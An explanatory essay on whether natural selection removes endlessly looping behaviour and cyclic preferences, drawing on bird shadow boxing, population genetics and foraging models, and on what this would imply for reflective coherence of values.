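# Does natural selection remove endlessly oscillating behaviour, and what would that show about reflective coherence?

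## What counts as endless oscillation, and what reflective coherence means

Some birds attack their own reflections in windows and car mirrors. Ornithologists call this shadow boxing and usually explain it as territorial defence, in which the bird mistakes its reflection for a rival. The reflection never retreats, so each attack tires the bird without changing its situation. *Shadow Boxing by Birds* (Roerig, 2013) collects reports of the behaviour in 78 species worldwide. In one, the American naturalist John Burroughs watched an eastern bluebird attack a window for two months with hardly an hour's pause. In another, Jack Skead observed a Cape wagtail in South Africa that attacked mirrors, windows and a shiny hubcap from daybreak until dark in the winter of 1950. He found the bird in very bad condition and presumed that it had neglected to feed.

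Endless oscillation here means an unproductive loop, in which behaviour keeps returning an organism to an earlier state and harms the organism without any benefit. Natural selection seems likely to remove such loops, since a bird that feeds its young ought to leave more descendants than one that spends the spring attacking its reflection in a window. One line of thought extends this to reflection. If selection removes such loops, evolved creatures should behave roughly as if they had stable goals, and a creature with stable goals that thought hard about its own values should eventually reach an answer and stay with it. The questions are whether selection does remove endless oscillation and, if so, whether that would tell us anything about where reflection ends.

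Nobody can yet say how many fewer offspring birds have because they attack their reflections, which is the only effect of the habit that matters to selection. According to All About Birds, in *A bird keeps flying into my window or car mirror on purpose*, the attacks usually fade within days or at most weeks, though they can exhaust the bird and distract it from more important activities. Daniel Klem, a specialist in window collisions whom Roerig quotes, had no record of a bird dying from a fight with its reflection, but in an older anecdote a starling was dead on the sill after a day of fighting. Netzley, Partridge and Gagné (2024), in *Shadow-boxing*, list the effects on individual birds and on populations among the major gaps in knowledge. No animal does anything for ever, so a loop counts as endless here if nothing it achieves would stop it.

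### Five senses of oscillation

The bird illustrates only one of five things that people might mean by oscillation. Another is functional oscillation, which is repeated back-and-forth behaviour that does something useful. A lizard that shuttles between sun and shade all day also keeps returning to places it has left, but this keeps its body temperature within bounds. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this kind of regulation to a thermostat that starts the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. The supplement notes that such processes turn up wherever a cell or a body benefits from keeping some property within a range. Breathing is also a functional oscillation, so selection does not remove oscillation as such.

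Someone's preferences are cyclic if the choices they would make between pairs of options form a loop. For example, a hiker might prefer the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the lake, and the lake to the coast.

The make-up of a population can also cycle over generations. Suppose a species has three inherited types of male, and each type outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. When one type is common, the type that beats it can spread, so each type can become common in turn.

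Last, a mind can keep revising its values without settling. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. A person might reason that it would be right to divert the trolley towards one victim, so pushing the man must be right too. They might then decide that pushing is wrong because it involves them more directly, and then begin again. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that the usual method for resolving such conflicts does not guarantee a single end point, so someone could oscillate among several.

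These five are logically independent. A hiker with cyclic preferences who is offered a single choice between the coast and the mountains just goes to the coast. The hiker goes in circles only if somebody offers the right swaps in the right order and the hiker accepts every one. The bird, on the most natural reading, repeats its behaviour without any cyclic preference. It consistently prefers a territory without rivals, but mistakes its reflection in the glass for a rival. In the cycling species, each male may behave the same way from maturity to death. The person who changes sides every week about the man on the bridge may have consistent preferences about other things, such as lunch. Evidence that selection removes unproductive loops is therefore not yet evidence about cyclic preferences, and still less about reflection, without a separate argument linking them.

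### Selection, fixed points and limit cycles

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and that offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews them and their critics. In Darwin's example, if long-legged wolves catch more prey and have long-legged cubs, long legs spread. Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or copies of its genes, that an organism with a given trait leaves. The actual number can differ because of chance events, such as lightning killing a very fit wolf.

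Selection can therefore remove a behaviour only if a heritable alternative exists and does better in the conditions the animals actually meet. Large panes of glass are a recent part of those conditions. A readiness to attack any rival on sight could have benefited bluebirds for a very long time before it led one to attack its own reflection in a window.

Selection does not always make one variant replace the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the models in which a trait spreads through a whole population can also produce stable mixtures and cycles with different parameter values. For example, two types might each spread when they are the rarer one. When each makes up half the population, neither has an advantage, so the mixture stays as it is.

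That mixture is a fixed point, a state that does not change once a process reaches it. In this example the population also returns to the fixed point after a disturbance, but not every fixed point has this property. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but a slight disturbance makes it fall. The same kind of instability can arise when a number *x* between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 3.2 × *x* × (1 − *x*). If *x* is exactly 0.6875, it never changes. Starting from 0.6, however, the values move away from that fixed point. They run 0.768, 0.570, 0.784, 0.541, and soon alternate between roughly 0.513 and 0.799 indefinitely.

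The alternation is a simple relative of a limit cycle, which is a closed path that a process approaches and then repeats forever. A pendulum clock, for example, ends up with the same swing even if the first push is somewhat larger or smaller. Other processes neither settle nor repeat. Asking whether reflection converges means asking which of these behaviours it resembles. To show that it converges, one has to show both that a resting point exists and that reflection reaches it.

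### Preferences and utility

Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It matters because of the idea of a utility function. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who applied this idea to self-improving machines in his talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), described a utility function as a real-valued weighting of how desirable different outcomes are. A utility function *u* represents someone's choices if it gives every option a number such that the person prefers X to Y exactly when *u*(X) is greater than *u*(Y). The numbers summarise the person's choices, and the person doesn't need to be aware of them.

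No such summary exists for a three-way cycle. If the hiker prefers coast to mountains, mountains to lake and lake to coast, the numbers must satisfy

*u*(coast) > *u*(mountains) > *u*(lake) > *u*(coast),

which makes *u*(coast) greater than itself. In the other direction, suppose that a person can compare any two options from a finite list, and that the comparisons are transitive throughout, ties included. Then a utility function is easy to build: score each option by the number of others it beats. Try this on the hiker and each destination beats exactly one other, so all three score 1. The scores report indifference where the hiker has three definite preferences.

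The proof depends on how we first define the options, and so does much of the later argument. If we describe the destinations as "the coast when the alternative was the mountains" and "the coast when the alternative was the lake", the contradiction disappears, because these are now different options and may have different numbers. With enough redescription, any behaviour can be made to fit some utility function. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, relays an observation by several people that even a creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function, namely one that assigns a 1 to whatever the creature does.

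Some redescription is still legitimate. The lizard picks sun over shade at nine and shade over sun at noon, but this isn't inconsistent, because its body temperature has changed. Adding temperature to the description lets an observer predict what the lizard will do tomorrow. An observer can't use the twitcher's utility function to predict anything, because it can be written down only after the twitch. The useful notion is therefore an approximate agent, meaning a creature whose behaviour an observer can predict well, though not perfectly, by ascribing to it a stable set of goals. An animal could turn out not to meet this definition.

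### Equilibrium, stability and coherence under reflection

Three terms describe what might happen when a thinker examines its own values. The oldest is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls made central to moral philosophy. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seem weaker until the judgements and principles fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow equilibrium, which permits only minor changes to the initial judgements, from a wide one, which is reached after considering a broad range of rival principles, arguments and background theories and may overturn those judgements. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". He also allowed that a person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection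 could affect where it ended.

Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when free to modify itself or build a successor, it would build only an agent that thinks the same way in that regard. The entry distinguishes this from self-approval. An agent that is content with any result above some threshold would happily build another agent like itself, but it might equally build one that always pursues the best possible result, since that would also clear the threshold. It approves of its own way of thinking but isn't committed to keeping it. An agent that values only paperclips, by contrast, would build only agents that value paperclips, so an agent can be reflectively stable without having good values.

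An agent has reflective coherence when further reflection on its values no longer changes them. In mathematical terms, its values are a fixed point of reflection. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong says that reflection ends when a morality is consistent by its own standards and its holder no longer feels an urge to change it. He warns that this description doesn't mention the values the person began with. Someone torn between preserving human cultures and protecting individual freedom could reach this point through a long and careful balancing of the two, or by simply dropping one of them, and a dropped value is unlikely to return.

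Suppose a woman has finally reconciled her principles with her verdict about the man on the bridge. She is in reflective equilibrium, but she lacks reflective coherence if an argument she hears tomorrow would unsettle her. Her brother would refuse any treatment that weakened his loyalty to his family, so he is reflectively stable with respect to loyalty. He has no equilibrium on the matter, though, because he has never worked out what to do when loyalty conflicts with honesty.

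Writers use these terms loosely. A 2013 comment on the forum LessWrong, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, notes that philosophers usually mean a temporary fit among judgements, whereas many of the forum's members mean a final, stable state, such as one might reach after considering every possible moral argument. The commenter had misread several posts by assuming the final, stable sense, and doubted that anyone knows whether human moral judgements would reach such a state or keep changing. "Coherence" by itself often means only having preferences that fit a utility function. David Udell's essay *Agency and Coherence* uses the similar term "reflexive coherence" to describe a creature whose automatic responses don't undo one another's work, which requires no reflection.

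### The inference from selection to reflection

The argument from selection to reflective coherence starts with the claim, from Udell's essay, that selection removes cycling. Udell imagines replicators, things that copy themselves, with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others never return to an earlier situation, so they reach situations that help them reproduce more reliably, and selection favours them.

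The second step is that evolved creatures are therefore approximate agents. This needs a separate reason, because an absence of loops is not enough to make something an agent; a rock at the foot of a hill does not cycle either. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that animals survived and reproduced better when they could pursue an outcome by general strategies that worked against many obstacles, and that such animals behave as though they want things. *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural*, a forum essay, gives a rival description of what selection and learning produce. It contends that humans and animals have no single fixed utility function, and that their values are influences on decisions which vary with the context.

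The third step is that such creatures' reflection should converge. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how humans examine what they care about, resolve internal tensions, and sometimes ask whether they have the right values at all. But someone can choose consistently at any given time without their values converging as they consider new arguments. A man might rank all his options without a cycle on Monday, read a book, and rank them quite differently on Tuesday, again without a cycle. Selection could have given him steady goals in everything that affected his ancestors' reproduction, and he might still keep changing his mind as he read more books.

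## The case that selection removes endless cycling

In talks in 2007 and 2008, Steve Omohundro gave an earlier and more concrete version of Udell's claim that selection removes cycling. The talks were mainly about self-improving machines, but he explained his reasoning with animals, and his argument about evolution doesn't depend on his argument about machines.

### Cycling as a waste of resources

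Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, using up fuel and an afternoon to end up where they started. Each leg takes them somewhere they prefer to where they were, so their preferences never give them a reason to stop, and the trip ends only when the fuel or the money runs out.

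Economists had long regarded such preferences as irrational. John von Neumann and others had proved that anyone who obeys certain axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Omohundro thought these axioms were a weak starting point for a system that had evolved in some complicated way, since there is no particular reason to expect such a system to obey them. He therefore restated the argument in terms of vulnerabilities, meaning anything that makes a system use up space, time, matter or usable energy without any benefit by its own standards. In his version of the theorem, a system without vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

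This restatement connects the theorem to evolution. Breaking an axiom does an animal no harm in itself, but animals need time and energy to survive and breed, so those that waste them will usually leave fewer offspring. The connection is imperfect because Omohundro's vulnerabilities are losses by the animal's own standards, whereas selection depends only on offspring. An animal past breeding age could waste its time without any effect on its fitness.

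Omohundro described dogs that chase their tails as caught in a circular loop. He also recalled a male bird that fought its reflection in a car's shiny bumper. It flew into the bumper for hours and returned every day for a month. He noted that it was not producing more offspring during that time. If such birds had evolved among cars with shiny bumpers, he argued, males that ignored the bumpers would have had more offspring than males that spent their days flying into them.

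Neither animal clearly has cyclic preferences, and nor do the birds that attack windows. The only example that does is the traveller, whom Omohundro invented. The animal examples support a broader claim about unproductive loops, which is that a habit that takes up a month of the breeding season probably reduces fitness enough for selection to act on it, whatever its cause.

Omohundro also set a limit to the argument. Evolution provides a strong pressure to be rational, he said, but "only in the situations that actually occur". In a talk that November, which he posted on Self-Aware Systems, he compared irrational habits to bugs in software and said that evolution fixes only those "currently being exploited". He expected people to behave very rationally in situations that their ancestors often faced, and to make systematic mistakes in new ones. (Self-improving machines, he thought, would look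 for their vulnerabilities in advance.)

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) stated the limit more narrowly, saying that evolution can put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. The bird example doesn't fit this version, because a bumper is not a competitor and gains nothing from the attacks, yet by Omohundro's own account a world full of bumpers would change how birds behave. The earlier wording, about situations that actually occur, is better.

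### Waste among simple replicators

Udell's version of the argument needs no psychology, because his replicators have only reflexes, whereas the traveller has preferences and could in principle notice the problem. In *Agency and Coherence*, which he labelled "spitballing", he describes two ways selection could act against incoherent reflexes: waste, which can happen in lifeless surroundings, and exploitation, which requires rivals.

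Suppose that a replicator must pass from situation A through B and C to D, where it can reproduce, and that it has a 5% chance of dying at each step. A replicator whose reflexes always lead forward reaches D with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. One that moves from C to D only half the time, and otherwise returns to A, reaches D about 75% of the time, because every extra circuit brings three more chances of dying. One that always returns from C to A never reproduces. Selection would therefore act against replicators that loop only some of the time, as well as those that loop endlessly. Udell counts such loops as wasteful, along with any series of steps that reaches a situation less reliably than another series would, even if it never doubles back.

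Selection doesn't need to build a utility function into a creature to remove endless cycling. Udell quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which someone trades five apples for something, trades that for two oranges, and trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple per round. Yudkowsky's idea is that an outside process can train a creature out of many such losses one at a time, without any part of the creature checking its behaviour as a whole. The creature then behaves roughly as though it had a single utility function.

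Udell's replicators start with random reflexes, so some are coherent from the beginning. In a real species, a better alternative has to arise by mutation and improve fitness enough for selection to favour it.

### How common and how costly a trap must be

Suppose that a heritable quirk makes its bearers get stuck in some trap, such as a reflecting surface, and has no other effect. Let *p* be the chance that a bearer meets the trap during its life, and let *c* be the fraction of its expected offspring that it then loses. The quirk reduces fitness by

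*s* = *p* × *c*.

This number is the selection coefficient. It is small when the trap is rare, because carriers that never meet the trap pass on the quirk at no disadvantage. Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, analysed the general case of a gene that every individual carries but only some express. They showed that selection on such a gene is weaker, so harmful mutations can accumulate and beneficial ones spread less easily.

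Chance also changes how common a gene is, because some animals leave more offspring than others through luck alone. Biologists call this genetic drift. It is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that the share of heads is often further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. In species that carry two copies of each gene, as most animals do, selection is ineffective against harmful mutations when *s* is below roughly 1/(2*N*ₑ), according to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022).

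With an effective population size of 10,000, this threshold is 0.00005. If the trap costs an animal 10% of its offspring, the outcome depends on how many bearers meet it:

| Bearers that meet the trap | Selection coefficient | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 20 times as large |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.00005 | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | one fifth as large |

A standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a new mutation will spread through the whole species. If each copy of the gene has the effect shown in the table, a quirk that matters to 1 bearer in 10,000 spreads about 81% as often as a mutation with no effect. A quirk that matters to 1 in 100 practically never spreads. The border between these cases is gradual. *Molecular Population Genetics*, a review, puts it at 1/*N*ₑ, twice as high as the border used here, but the effect of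 the 1-in-100 quirk is still well above it and that of the 1-in-10,000 quirk is well below.

An effective size of 10,000 is about the smallest that Lynch and colleagues report. At a million, which they describe as large for a multicellular species, the threshold falls to 0.0000005. The disadvantage from the trap that only 1 bearer in 10,000 meets would then be twenty times the threshold. The example with an effective size of 10,000 therefore understates what selection can do in many species.

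Severe harm doesn't guarantee removal either. Lehtonen (2020), in *Longevity and the drift barrier*, discusses a thought experiment by the biologist Peter Medawar about 1,000 test tubes, of which 10% break at random each month and are replaced by new ones. If every tube contained a device that shattered it at the age of 100 months, the device would hardly ever go off, because only about 1 tube in 38,000 lasts that long. Selection against the device would therefore be very weak, even though it is always fatal when it goes off. Lehtonen's formula implies that, with an effective population size of 1,000, selection can't remove such a device if it goes off after about 69 months.

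Genetic data support the link between rarity and weak selection. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells while it has food and gathers into a multicellular body when it starves, so many generations can pass with little use of the genes for this social stage. In *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (2019), de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues compared 67 strains and identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more than others, in a pattern that suggested selection weakened by rare use rather than an evolutionary contest between social strategies.

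Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, found a similar result in thale cress, a small weed, using data from more than 200 experimental treatments. Genes that were active in only a few treatments showed signs of weaker selection against harmful changes, even after the researchers controlled for how active each gene was overall. Both studies support the factor *p* in the calculation, but neither concerns behaviour, so they don't show how large *p* is for any actual loop.

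Even above the threshold, removal can be slow. An alternative with an advantage of 0.001 needs about 9,200 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. Even if every bird with the quirk met a shiny bumper and lost a tenth of its offspring as a result, the same change would take about 90 generations. These figures apply only if animals can lose the quirk without losing anything else. If the only birds that ignored reflections were also slower to attack real rivals, they might lose more offspring by losing territories than they gained by ignoring bumpers. The loop could then persist even where reflections were common.

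### Rivals that exploit a loop

Rivals could make a rare trap common. Udell points out that incoherent replicators in lifeless surroundings meet traps only at random. A rival that profits from a bad reflex can set it off repeatedly. If rivals raised the share of bearers of the reflex that meet the trap from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the selection coefficient would increase a hundredfold, from well below the threshold to well above it. Udell describes incoherent replicators as pools of resources for coherent ones, and expects the pressure against incoherence to increase once a population of coherent ones exists. Omohundro had made much the same argument about competing species, which he said have an incentive to find and exploit each other's irrational behaviour.

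This can't be how coherence first arises, because it requires coherent rivals to exist already. Those rivals must also find the weakness. *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences* (Turocy 2005), a preliminary working paper in economics, raises this problem for the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences accepts a series of trades that leaves them where they began but poorer. An exploiter has to discover that the preferences are cyclic before setting up the trades. Turocy thought the right conditions were unlikely to arise in nature by chance, and that the information requirements for a deliberate exploiter were "perhaps implausibly stringent".

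An exploiter who sees the traveller leave Palo Alto for San Francisco, and then San Francisco for Berkeley, has no evidence of a cycle, because both choices fit an ordinary ranking with Berkeley at the top. To detect the cycle, the exploiter also has to see the traveller leave Berkeley for Palo Alto. With ten places, there are 45 pairs to compare and 120 sets of three that might contain a cycle.

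But a rival doesn't have to work any of this out. If many animals of one species shared the same cycle for long enough, selection could favour members of another species that happened to make the profitable offers in the right order. We would need evidence about real animals to know whether this happens.

### Whether cyclic choice has any benefit

If rivals seldom find a cycle, even a small benefit might be enough for selection to keep it. Turocy therefore asked whether cyclic choice could achieve anything that consistent choice could not. His model has three goods, say berries, seeds and insects. A forager repeatedly comes across two of the three, at random, and can eat only one. The probability of each pair is fixed, whatever the forager chose before. The forager aims only for a certain long-run share of each food in its diet.

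There are three pairs and two ways to choose from each, so the forager has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, which Turocy calls choice functions. Six of these amount to ranking the foods from best to worst. The other two are cycles, which run in opposite directions.

Consider the cycle in which the forager takes berries over seeds, seeds over insects, and insects over berries. If the three pairs are equally common, it eats a third of each food. No single ranking gives this diet, because every pair contains something better than the food ranked last, so the forager never eats that food. But it can get the same diet by switching at random among three rankings:

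| Rule | Berries | Seeds | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Berries, then seeds, then insects | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Seeds, then insects, then berries | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Insects, then berries, then seeds | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Equal mix of the three rankings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

This works because each of these rankings differs from the cyclic rule on just one pair. The ranking with berries on top replaces some insects with berries, the one with seeds on top replaces some berries with seeds, and the one with insects on top replaces some seeds with insects. If these replacements are equally large, they cancel out.

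If some pairs are more common than others, the forager can keep the replacements equal by using a ranking less often when the pair it affects is more common. For example, suppose half of all offers are seeds and insects, a third are berries and insects, and a sixth are berries and seeds. The forager should use the rankings that put berries, seeds and insects first, respectively, in the proportions 3:6:2. Its diet will be one sixth berries, one half seeds and one third insects, exactly as under the cyclic rule.

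The opposite cycle matches a mix of the other three rankings in the same way. A forager that uses only rankings can therefore reach any diet that it could reach by sometimes using cyclic rules. Turocy proves this geometrically by representing each possible diet as a point in a triangle, where the six rankings form the corners of a hexagon and the two cyclic rules lie inside it. A random mix of at most three corners can produce any point in the hexagon. The result extends to any finite number of goods, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

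Turocy concludes that, in this setting at least, violating transitivity has a potential disadvantage and no benefit. But a forager that mixes rankings is not obviously more consistent than one that follows a cycle. With the equal mix in the table, it takes berries over seeds, seeds over insects, and insects over berries two times in three each, so its usual choices still form a cycle. Turocy recognised this problem and showed that other mixes avoid it. Here the forager could rank berries first, seeds second and insects third half the time, and reverse that ranking the other half. Each food would again make up a third of its diet, and the forager would have no usual preference between any two.

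Turocy's argument also assumes that animals can randomise and lose nothing by doing so. A forager that needed all three foods and could not randomise would do better with a cycle than with any fixed ranking. Real animals may also be able to choose according to what they have recently eaten. An animal that prefers insects when it is short of protein is no more inconsistent than the lizard that moves between sun and shade. Turocy's model leaves out such changes in the animal's condition, and in some richer models inconsistent choice does benefit the animal.

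### The cost of being consistent

Consistency may also take time or effort. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compared a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with one that takes 0.99 units but is incoherent on 1% of its steps. The commenter said the faster agent wins on average for up to 68 steps. Its chance of taking *n* steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.505 for 68 steps and just under one half for 69.

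This calculation fits a race in which the first to finish takes everything and a single error is ruinous. The hasty agent always finishes first unless it makes an error, so it wins more than half the time when the race is 68 steps or shorter. Two animals running for the same piece of food might be in roughly this position.

The result is different for a task that animals repeat many times, where fitness depends on how often they succeed. If every error ruins an attempt and the agent still spends the full time on it, the hasty agent's rate of success is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ times the careful agent's. The two rates are equal for one-step tasks, and the careful agent's is higher for longer ones. If an error only means repeating the step, the rates are equal at every length, because the repeated steps take exactly as much time as the hasty agent saves by hurrying.

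These results depend on the saving and the error rate both being 1%. If haste saved 10% of the time at the same error rate, the hasty agent would successfully complete more tasks of up to ten steps in a given time, even if every error ruined the attempt. The objection is therefore good reason to expect evolved creatures to be somewhat inconsistent, especially in short tasks. The commenter accepted that the calculation no longer applies once a coherent agent can exploit incoherent ones, but added that such an agent has to be able to evolve first.

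But the errors in this example are random, so after one error the hasty agent still has a 99% chance of getting the next step right. A replicator whose reflex always turns C back into A will repeat that error every time it reaches C. It will never finish, so saving a little time on each step doesn't help it.

The objection that consistency itself reduces fitness is stronger when the loop is rare. A mechanism for detecting and breaking loops would reduce the fitness of every animal that carried it, including the many that never met a trap. If, as in the earlier example, 1 animal in 10,000 meets the trap and loses 10% of its offspring, perfect protection would increase average fitness by only 0.001%. If the mechanism also reduced every carrier's offspring by 0.01%, the loss would be ten times the gain, so selection would act against the mechanism and leave the loop in place.

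## The case that selection can favour inconsistent choice

Turocy's forager gained nothing from a cyclic rule, because it could always get the same diet from a mix of rankings. The biologist Alasdair Houston, the mathematician John McNamara and their colleagues have described other foragers for which choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is part of the best possible strategy.

### An unchosen option as insurance

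*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an animal can maximise its fitness and still choose in a cycle, because an option it ignores today may save it after a run of bad luck. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes the model, following the philosopher Samir Okasha. An animal has to survive the winter and has three ways of feeding, which are equally nutritious but differ in the chance of finding food and in the risk from predators. Its best choice depends on its energy reserves, and over a range of intermediate reserves the best strategy is intransitive.

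A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal must eat once in the next two days or starve. Each day it visits one feeding site, and the sites open today will also be open tomorrow. Once it has eaten, it can hide in complete safety. Site A has no predators, but visitors find food only 20% of the time. At site B, predators kill 20% of visitors, and survivors find food 50% of the time. Site C is as dangerous as B, but survivors find food 95% of the time.

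If only A and B are open, an animal that starts at A has a 20% chance of eating at once. Otherwise it goes to B on the second day, where its chance of surviving and eating is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Its overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. If it starts at B, the chance is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 56%, so B is better. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Sites open on both days | Chance of survival, by first choice | Best first choice |
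|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 52%, B 56% | B |
| B and C | B 70%, C 79% | C |
| A and C | A 81%, C 79% | A |

The animal should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. C beats B because it offers more food at the same risk. But when C is available, an animal can try A first, since it can fall back on C the next day if it finds nothing. B is a much worse fallback, so an animal with only A and B should risk B immediately and keep the second day in reserve.

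The cycle depends on that second day. On the last day, a hungry animal should go wherever it is most likely to survive and eat, so it should rank C first (76%), B second (40%) and A last (20%). An animal that has already eaten should hide. As in the winter model, only the animal between these extremes, hungry but with another day to find food, has a reason to choose in a cycle.

### Options that carry news about the future

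McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, obtained a cycle without any change in the animal's reserves. Their forager maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. Each food takes a certain time to handle, during which the animal can't eat anything else, and foods can appear or disappear. According to a press release from the University of Bristol, where the three worked, earlier results of this kind had relied on changes in the individual's state, so this one is more general.

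In one of their examples, the three foods have these properties:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time | Chance of disappearing, per unit of time | Chance of reappearing, per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Eating a food does not use it up, so B stays available for about 1,000 units of time on average, whereas A and C are usually gone after two.

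To maximise its rate, the animal should choose the food with the highest value of

energy − (handling time × value of time),

where the value of time is what the animal could otherwise expect to gain per unit of time. If this value were the same whatever foods were present, each food would have a single score, and choices based on a single score can't form a cycle. But B's presence changes the value of time. While B is there, the animal can keep eating it and gain about 1.6 per unit, so time spent on another food is expensive.

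Without B, the animal has little else to do with its time. Suppose it sees only A and C. Choosing C would free it ten units earlier than choosing A, but at a cost of 2 units of energy. Each of the three foods has at most about a 2% chance of being there for it to use in those ten units. Even if every such chance were worth 20 units of energy, they would add up to only 3 × 0.02 × 20 = 1.2. The value of time is therefore at most about 0.12, which gives these scores:

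| Food | Score with B present (time worth 1.6) | Score with B absent (time worth 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 − 32 = −12 | 20 − 2.4 = 17.6 |
| B | 8 − 8 = 0 | – |
| C | 18 − 16 = 2 | 18 − 1.2 = 16.8 |

So the animal should take B over A, C over B, and A over C. No fixed value of time would produce all three choices, because B beats A only if time is worth more than 0.8, and A beats C only if time is worth less than 0.2.

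In this example, B is about 500 times as persistent as A or C. The result proves that a cycle can be optimal, but it doesn't show how often real foods differ enough to make one optimal.

### Adding an option that the animal doesn't choose

Regularity is the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. It seems like an easy rule to follow. A diner who always orders fish when the menu offers fish and chicken might switch to a newly added steak, but it would be strange if adding steak led the diner to order chicken.

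Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, found that a foraging animal with intermediate reserves can do best by choosing B when offered only A and B, but A when C is also available. His models gave this result both when the options persist and when they change.

The two-day example works the same way. With only A and B open, the animal should start at B. If C opens too, the animal should start at A, which gives it an 81% chance of survival, against 79% for C and 70% for B. It may never visit C. In the energy example, adding B to A and C makes the animal switch from A to C, because spending 20 units of time on A is no longer worthwhile when B is available.

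### The assumption that separates these models from Turocy's

In Turocy's model, the probability of each pair of foods is the same at every encounter, so the foods on offer can't be used to predict what will come next. They can in the models of Houston, McNamara and Trimmer, because a site that is open today will be open tomorrow, or a food that is present now is likely to be there after the next meal.

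The two-day example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that tomorrow's sites had no connection with today's, so that a hungry animal always had the same chance, *F*, of surviving the second day. A site where visitors escape predators with probability *s* and then find food with probability *f* would give a chance of survival of

*s* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *F*).

This formula doesn't depend on which other site is open today, so each site has one score and the cycle disappears. The cycle in the energy example also disappears if the next set of foods is independent of the present one, because the value of time then no longer depends on what the animal sees.

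Turocy's assumption seems the less realistic of the two for many animals. A bush with ripe berries this morning will probably have some this afternoon. His proof still holds for the forager he described, but it can't show that cyclic choice is useless in general. (His forager also aimed for a particular diet rather than for survival or energy.)

### Inconsistent choice as protection against noise

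An animal's nervous system can also make cyclic choice useful, even when the options give no information about the future. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) studied how people compare options when evidence arrives gradually. Three experiments indicated that people use what the researchers call selective integration, discarding information about whichever option looks worse at that moment.

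Suppose that three options have equal totals but receive their evidence in a different order:

| Option | First sample | Second sample | Third sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

Someone comparing X with Y sees X ahead in the first two samples and Y ahead in the third. If they discard the lower number each time, they credit X with 6 + 4 = 10 and Y with 6, so they choose X. By the same method they choose Y over Z and Z over X. In a fourth experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues used equally valued options with this circular structure and found that people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, meaning the choices they made more than half the time formed a cycle.

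Discarding evidence can lead to mistakes. An option with samples of 7, 3 and 3 has a higher total than one with three 4s, but selective integration reduces the totals to 7 and 8, so the person picks the worse option. The advantage of discarding evidence comes from "late" noise, meaning random disturbance that affects the decision after sensory processing. Suppose one option's samples are all 5 and the other's are all 4. The totals are 15 and 12, a difference of 3. With late noise of standard deviation 5 in this difference, the person will choose the worse option about 27% of the time. If they discard the lower sample in each pair, the difference is 15 and the error rate falls to about 0.1%.

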